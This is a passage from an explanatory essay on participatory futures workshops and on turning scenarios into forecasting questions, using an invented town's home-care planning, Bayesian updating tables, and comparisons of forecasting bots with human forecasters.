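People thought of the government first, but gave higher priority to what publishers and schools could do. They ranked bans and strict limits on AI near the bottom. Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalised systems on their data, but this was among the highest priorities for its type of harm.

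A ministry could learn something from this about what people value, though the sample doesn't represent any particular population. Raters agreed with almost everything, averaging 5.65 out of 7, so a high score means little by itself. The spread of the scores is more informative. For example, raters gave high priority to limiting AI in journalism but disagreed sharply about whether publishers should do it, so a minister could expect an argument over that.

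Experts also influenced this process. One researcher replaced three of the ten worst harms, including clickbait, with others that seemed easier to regulate. The team also dropped suggestions that no policy could carry out, such as families encouraging each other to take breaks from the news. A language model then condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policy makers. A team member with policy experience checked them, but no policy maker has tested them. Some of the proposals, such as punishing people who share false information, would be dangerous if a government simply adopted them.

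*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop on how far AI developers should let others use, study and change their systems. Smith, Patel and colleagues invited professionals from universities, companies, charities and government, and 75 registered. Groups of seven to nine first imagined the world they wanted in ten years, then planned actions, and finally listed open research questions. The organisers chose not to seek consensus because they thought it would suppress minority views.

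Participants easily agreed on visions of shared prosperity, human connection, democratic control and a healthy environment, but they disagreed when they had to say what anyone should do. One group's actions included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." Some participants wanted legal protection for developers who release open systems, while others wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harm.

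The action plans were therefore more informative than the visions for an institution that wants to know what people value, since it can assume without a workshop that people favour prosperity. The participants were specialists, but the river town's two tables on families also agreed on the aim and disagreed about the means.

The workshop's published summary lists actions under eight headings, such as "Develop sustainable funding and fair attribution systems", without saying who should carry them out. A common objection to future workshops is similar, that everyone approves the results but no one is responsible for them. Bayer adds that facilitators can rarely help once the workshop is over, so the group has to plan well enough to continue alone. The invented council has promised a written reply to every proposal, and it could strengthen that promise by including a named official and a date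 in each reply. Officials would then find it harder to answer only "Noted with interest", since someone would have to sign the reply.

### Learning as the aim

People who run workshops often measure success with a feedback form at the end of the day. Participants usually enjoy the day and say so, but this doesn't show that anyone can use the results. The Turkish students who forecast demand for phones rated their scenarios as useful even though the scenarios had made their forecasts worse.

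Defenders of the method can reply that a future workshop belongs to its participants and succeeds if they come away better able to act, whatever the council does with the paper. Jungk would have agreed with much of this. Bayer develops the argument using transformative learning, a theory of adult education associated with the American scholar Jack Mezirow. In this theory, something unsettles a person's view of the world, the person reflects on it critically with others, and a new view takes shape. The critique phase may unsettle people, for instance when they hear how others live. The implementation phase lets them practise acting on what they have learned.

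The fit is imperfect, as Bayer partly concedes, because a future workshop sets aside no time for reflection. Her evidence is what participants have said. Pupils told her that developing ideas for their school and being able to carry them out was new to them. After another facilitator's workshop, a teacher wrote that school was fun again and that the feeling had lasted. These effects are worthwhile, and a satisfaction questionnaire would probably miss the second, which took time to show. But the teacher may have been unusual, and Bayer acknowledges that no scientific study has tested the effect.

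The reply is also fair only if the organisers were open about the aim. The river town invited its residents to work out how it should care for old people, not to build their civic confidence, and some of them had to find someone to sit with a husband or mother for two Saturdays. For them, having learned a lot would hardly make up for a council that ignored the result.

A town could test the claim about learning at little cost. For its next workshop, the river town could recruit 48 volunteers, draw 24 by lot and offer the others a place the following year. Before the workshop and a year later, it would ask all 48 whether they know whom to approach at the council about care, and whether they have approached anyone. If 6 of the 24 people still waiting had approached someone, about 14 of the participants would need to have done so for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Such a small test would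 detect only a large effect, but that is what the method's supporters describe.

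## Turning scenarios into questions for forecasters

The river town's council can compare its four projects across all six scenarios without estimating how likely each scenario is. Its next decision is harder to make without such estimates. In 2029 it must sign or refuse a ten-year lease on larger premises for the public home-care service, and the money will be wasted if people outside the service end up providing most of the care.

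### Who supplies what

The residents could supply the possibilities and say which ones matter, and practised forecasters could supply the probabilities. The residents know about the carers' unpaid hours and the key to the flood gate. But they have also spent two Saturdays picturing 2040, and the probabilities they gave separately for who will provide the most care added up to 140%. Outside forecasters haven't done that exercise, and many have a track record that the council can look up.

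Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, recommend a similar combination to American foreign policy makers. They think scenarios are too broad and forecasts too narrow. RAND's four scenarios for China's place in the world in 2050 ranged from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China", and planners can't prepare for both at a reasonable cost. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but a government wants to know how far China will threaten its interests over decades. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggest breaking each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers give some indication of which future is coming.

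Experts or researchers wrote the scenarios in all the projects described below. Having lay people write them is a reasonable but untested extension.

### From a scenario to a question

The town follows five steps.

1. Take a scenario and ask what would already look different within two years if the town were heading that way.
2. Keep the signs that are much likelier on the way to one outcome than on the way to the others.
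3. Write each sign as a question with a threshold, a date and a source for the answer.
4. Collect a probability from each forecaster separately and take the median.
5. Update the scenarios when a forecast moves or an answer arrives.

The second step eliminates more than people expect. One table proposes "More people over 80 live in the town", which is nearly certain whoever does the caring, so it can't help distinguish between the outcomes. One of Scoblic and Tetlock's own examples has the same fault. For the path to "Triumphant China", they ask whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. That was unlikely under any of the four scenarios, so a "no" would do very little to distinguish them.

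For the third step, Scoblic and Tetlock use the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

The invented group that wrote the story of Ines first asks "Will home care get worse?" and then "Will the public service provide a tenth fewer hours by the end of 2028?" A clairvoyant could not answer the second question without knowing which year to compare with and whether to count hours that the council pays a private firm to deliver. The final version is in the first row of this table.

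| Question | Source for the answer | Outcome it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Will the council's own staff deliver at least 10% fewer hours of home care in 2028 than in 2027? | The council's care report, due in June 2029 | Public services (if the answer is no) |
| Will at least six private home-care firms hold a licence for the town on 31 December 2028? (There are three now.) | The public register of care providers | Private firms |
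| Will the housing association offer any tenant a rent discount for helping a neighbour by 31 December 2028? | The association's published terms | Anyone else |

Scoblic and Tetlock give two reasons not to rely on watching the news for signs of a scenario, though it would be less work. People who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere. People are also bad at judging which events matter as they happen, as a statistical analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s found. A fixed question prevents people from deciding afterwards what counts as a sign.

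### What Foretell tried

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a simplified version of this proposal in 2020 with a forecasting website called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe three scenarios for 2025 based on two uncertainties, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise and whether the American AI industry would boom. They left out the fourth combination, falling tensions with a declining industry, because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

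They broke each scenario down into trends that would precede it and chose measurable quantities to represent each trend. For rising tensions, these were trade, visas for exceptionally able Chinese applicants, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast such quantities.

Page and colleagues then compared each crowd forecast with a projection of the historical trend. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The projection's 95% confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the "trend departure" was 142/156, or about 0.9. Dividing by the interval makes a departure count for less when a quantity has historically varied a lot. The average for the four measures of tension was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth would have raised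 the average to 0.8.

The crowd's forecasts pointed towards the two scenarios in which tensions rise, but the one for remote software jobs pointed the other way, with a departure of 5.2, far larger than any other. This measure would have outweighed the rest in a single total for each scenario. Page and colleagues did not calculate such totals because they thought that, with so few measures, doing so would mainly magnify errors.

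They were right that relations would get worse. But trade in goods came to about $650 billion in 2021, almost exactly what the trend had implied and far above the crowd's figure. Trade was evidently a poor measure of tension. The town could make the same mistake with home-care hours, which might fall because many staff caught flu one winter.

Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has now closed it. RAND counts 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions in the archive. The scores show who forecast well, but not whether the questions pointed to the right scenarios.

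### Updating the four outcomes

Bayes' rule gives how much a sign should change the probabilities. The town starts with the residents' rescaled answers about who will provide the most hours of care in 2040: 0.32 for relatives, 0.25 for public services, and 0.21 each for private firms and for anyone else.

Forecasters then assume each outcome in turn and estimate how likely the sign would be. If relatives provide the most care in 2040, a fall of a tenth in public care hours by the end of 2028 would be fairly likely, so they give it a probability of 0.6. If public services provide the most, they would have to shrink and then recover, so forecasters give the fall only 0.2. They give it 0.6 if private firms provide the most care and 0.4 if anyone else does.

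| Provider of most care in 2040 | Starting probability | Chance of the sign under this outcome | Product | Probability if the sign occurs | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Public services | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Private firms | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.126 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Anyone else | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
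| Sum | 0.99 | | 0.452 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each product is the chance that both the outcome and the sign occur. Their sum, 0.452, is the total chance of the sign. If public hours fall, only these four possibilities remain, so the town divides each product by the sum. For relatives, 0.192/0.452 is 0.42. The last column repeats the calculation with the chance that the sign doesn't occur under each outcome (0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6).

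The sign cuts the probability for public services by more than half, which matters for the lease. It was equally likely under relatives and private firms, so it doesn't help the council choose between them, and relatives are still about one and a half times as likely as private firms. The question about licences is meant to separate those two.

The council can use the forecasts before the care report comes out in 2029. If the forecasters put the chance of a fall at 70% in early 2028, the council can average the last two columns with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Public services then get 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.37, or about 0.19, and relatives get 0.37. Scoblic and Tetlock regard this as the main advantage over older systems of warning signs, since a change in the forecast is useful before anything has happened.

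The result here depends more on the starting figures than on the sign. The residents started from 0.32 for relatives, and the sign raised that to 0.42. If they had started from 0.60 for relatives, 0.20 for public services and 0.10 for each of the others, the same sign would have raised the figure for relatives to 0.72. The council should therefore also run the calculation with the specialists' starting figures.

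Asking about related signs can also distort the result. Suppose somebody adds a question about whether the waiting list for home care will grow, with the same four chances. Multiplying them in as well would lower public services from 0.11 to 0.04. But the list grows because the hours fall, so the town would be counting the same news twice. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varying the questions, as a careful investor varies the shares in a portfolio.

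### Forecasts inside a scenario

Forecasters can also estimate what would happen if a scenario came true. Such a conditional forecast helps to show what people actually disagree about.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the American economy: 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

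The researchers wrote three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, it handles almost all five-day software jobs, and driverless taxis go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. AI may already be close to the slow scenario's mark for software, since METR's November figure for task length was up to 27 hours, so scenarios may need updating within a year.

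Participants forecast the economy both overall and on the assumption of each scenario. These are the median forecasts, with the two groups of AI experts combined:

| Group | Annual growth 2045–2049: overall | If progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050: overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
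| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

People within a group differed more from each other than the groups did. Karger and colleagues found that most of the economists' disagreement about the long run was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy in a given scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different things of AI.

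A simplified example shows how this can happen. Someone's overall forecast is roughly the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose two economists both expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force after rapid progress and 59% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, about the gap between the survey's lower and upper quartiles. Their overall forecasts differ by only about half a percentage point. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 59% otherwise, but one expects 50% of adults in the labour force after rapid progress and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts differ by 1.4 points.

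The scenarios may have caused some of this disagreement. They describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so each participant had to guess at regulation and adoption. Two people who disagreed about the rapid scenario may have been imagining different versions of it. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists also gave overall forecasts that were arithmetically inconsistent with their forecasts for the rapid scenario, even after the researchers had pointed out inconsistencies and invited corrections.

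The river town can use a conditional forecast to address the open question of whether the sixty care workers would move into home care. The council asks, "If the care home closes before 2032, how many of its care workers will work in home care in the town a year later?" Forecasters who disagree about the closure can still compare their answers, but nobody can score those answers if the home stays open.

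A conditional forecast doesn't show what a decision would cause. Forecasters might think public hours are more likely to fall if the council refuses the lease only because they assume that a council that refuses is already short of money. In that case, signing wouldn't save the hours. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scenarios, since a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too.

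### Who could do the forecasting

A town could ask volunteers on a public forecasting site, hire professional forecasters, or use bots. A bot is a program that passes a question to a language model, usually lets it search for news, and returns a probability. Until recently, bots were the weakest choice.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20 points per question behind, and by spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the best models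 had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own benchmark.

The forecaster De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He has been working with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the Metaculus results support his later view.

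The choice of bots matters because adding weak ones makes the average worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. The town would have to choose its bots before knowing which do best, so it could expect a score somewhere between those of the best bots and the full group.

Forecasters have less information when a question is local. Metaculus has asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a subject thousands of articles cover, but almost nobody has written about home-care hours in a town of 60,000 people. A bot and a professional from another city would both start with little more than the national trend. The town gives them the figures for the past ten years and a page of facts from residents, including the carers' unpaid hours. It leaves out the scenarios, because scenarios made the Turkish students' forecasts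 of phone demand worse.

The town also has three bots answer the same 20 one-year questions as its residents and specialists. Forecasters have to be compared with each other because a hit rate depends on how hard the questions are, as Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. With only 20 questions, the comparison could identify a very bad bot but couldn't rank the good ones.

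### What forecasters can't answer

Some scenarios, such as the resident's note about the robot that brings the coffee, yield no question because they give a forecaster nothing to check. A facilitator can sometimes make a vague scenario usable by asking its author what would appear in the council's accounts if it came true. If nothing would, the scenario may still be worth discussing, but it isn't ready for forecasters.

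Distant scenarios resolve too late to make good forecasting questions. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away, and the town's main question concerns an outcome thirteen years away. Asking about short-term signs doesn't remove this difficulty. Forecasters will learn in 2029 whether public hours fell, but nobody can check until 2040 whether that was three times as likely on the way to relatives as on the way to public services. The town therefore asks several people for these chances and publishes the whole range. If the range includes the possibility that a sign is equally likely whatever the outcome, the sign isn't worth watching.

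People may also have a reason to distort the forecasts. Page and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good faith. A private care firm could enter forecasts that make the lease look pointless. In a small town, a few accounts might be enough, although taking the median makes this harder.

Forecasting can't answer questions about values. Karger and colleagues asked participants about six policies, including a guaranteed public job for any adult who wants one. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any of the other policies, but only 13.7% of economists supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Those who didn't support it evidently had other reasons, such as cost or a dislike of the state as an employer, and a better forecast of its effect on the labour force wouldn't have settled the matter.

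A forecaster can estimate what a wage for relatives would cost the town, how many daughters would leave their jobs to claim it, and how many residents would vote for it. But it is up to the residents to decide whether anyone should have to look after a parent. A forecast doesn't settle whether to sign the lease either. If the probability that public services will provide the most care falls to 0.11, the finance officer may take this as a reason not to sign, while a resident who wants public care may take it as a reason to sign and hire more carers.
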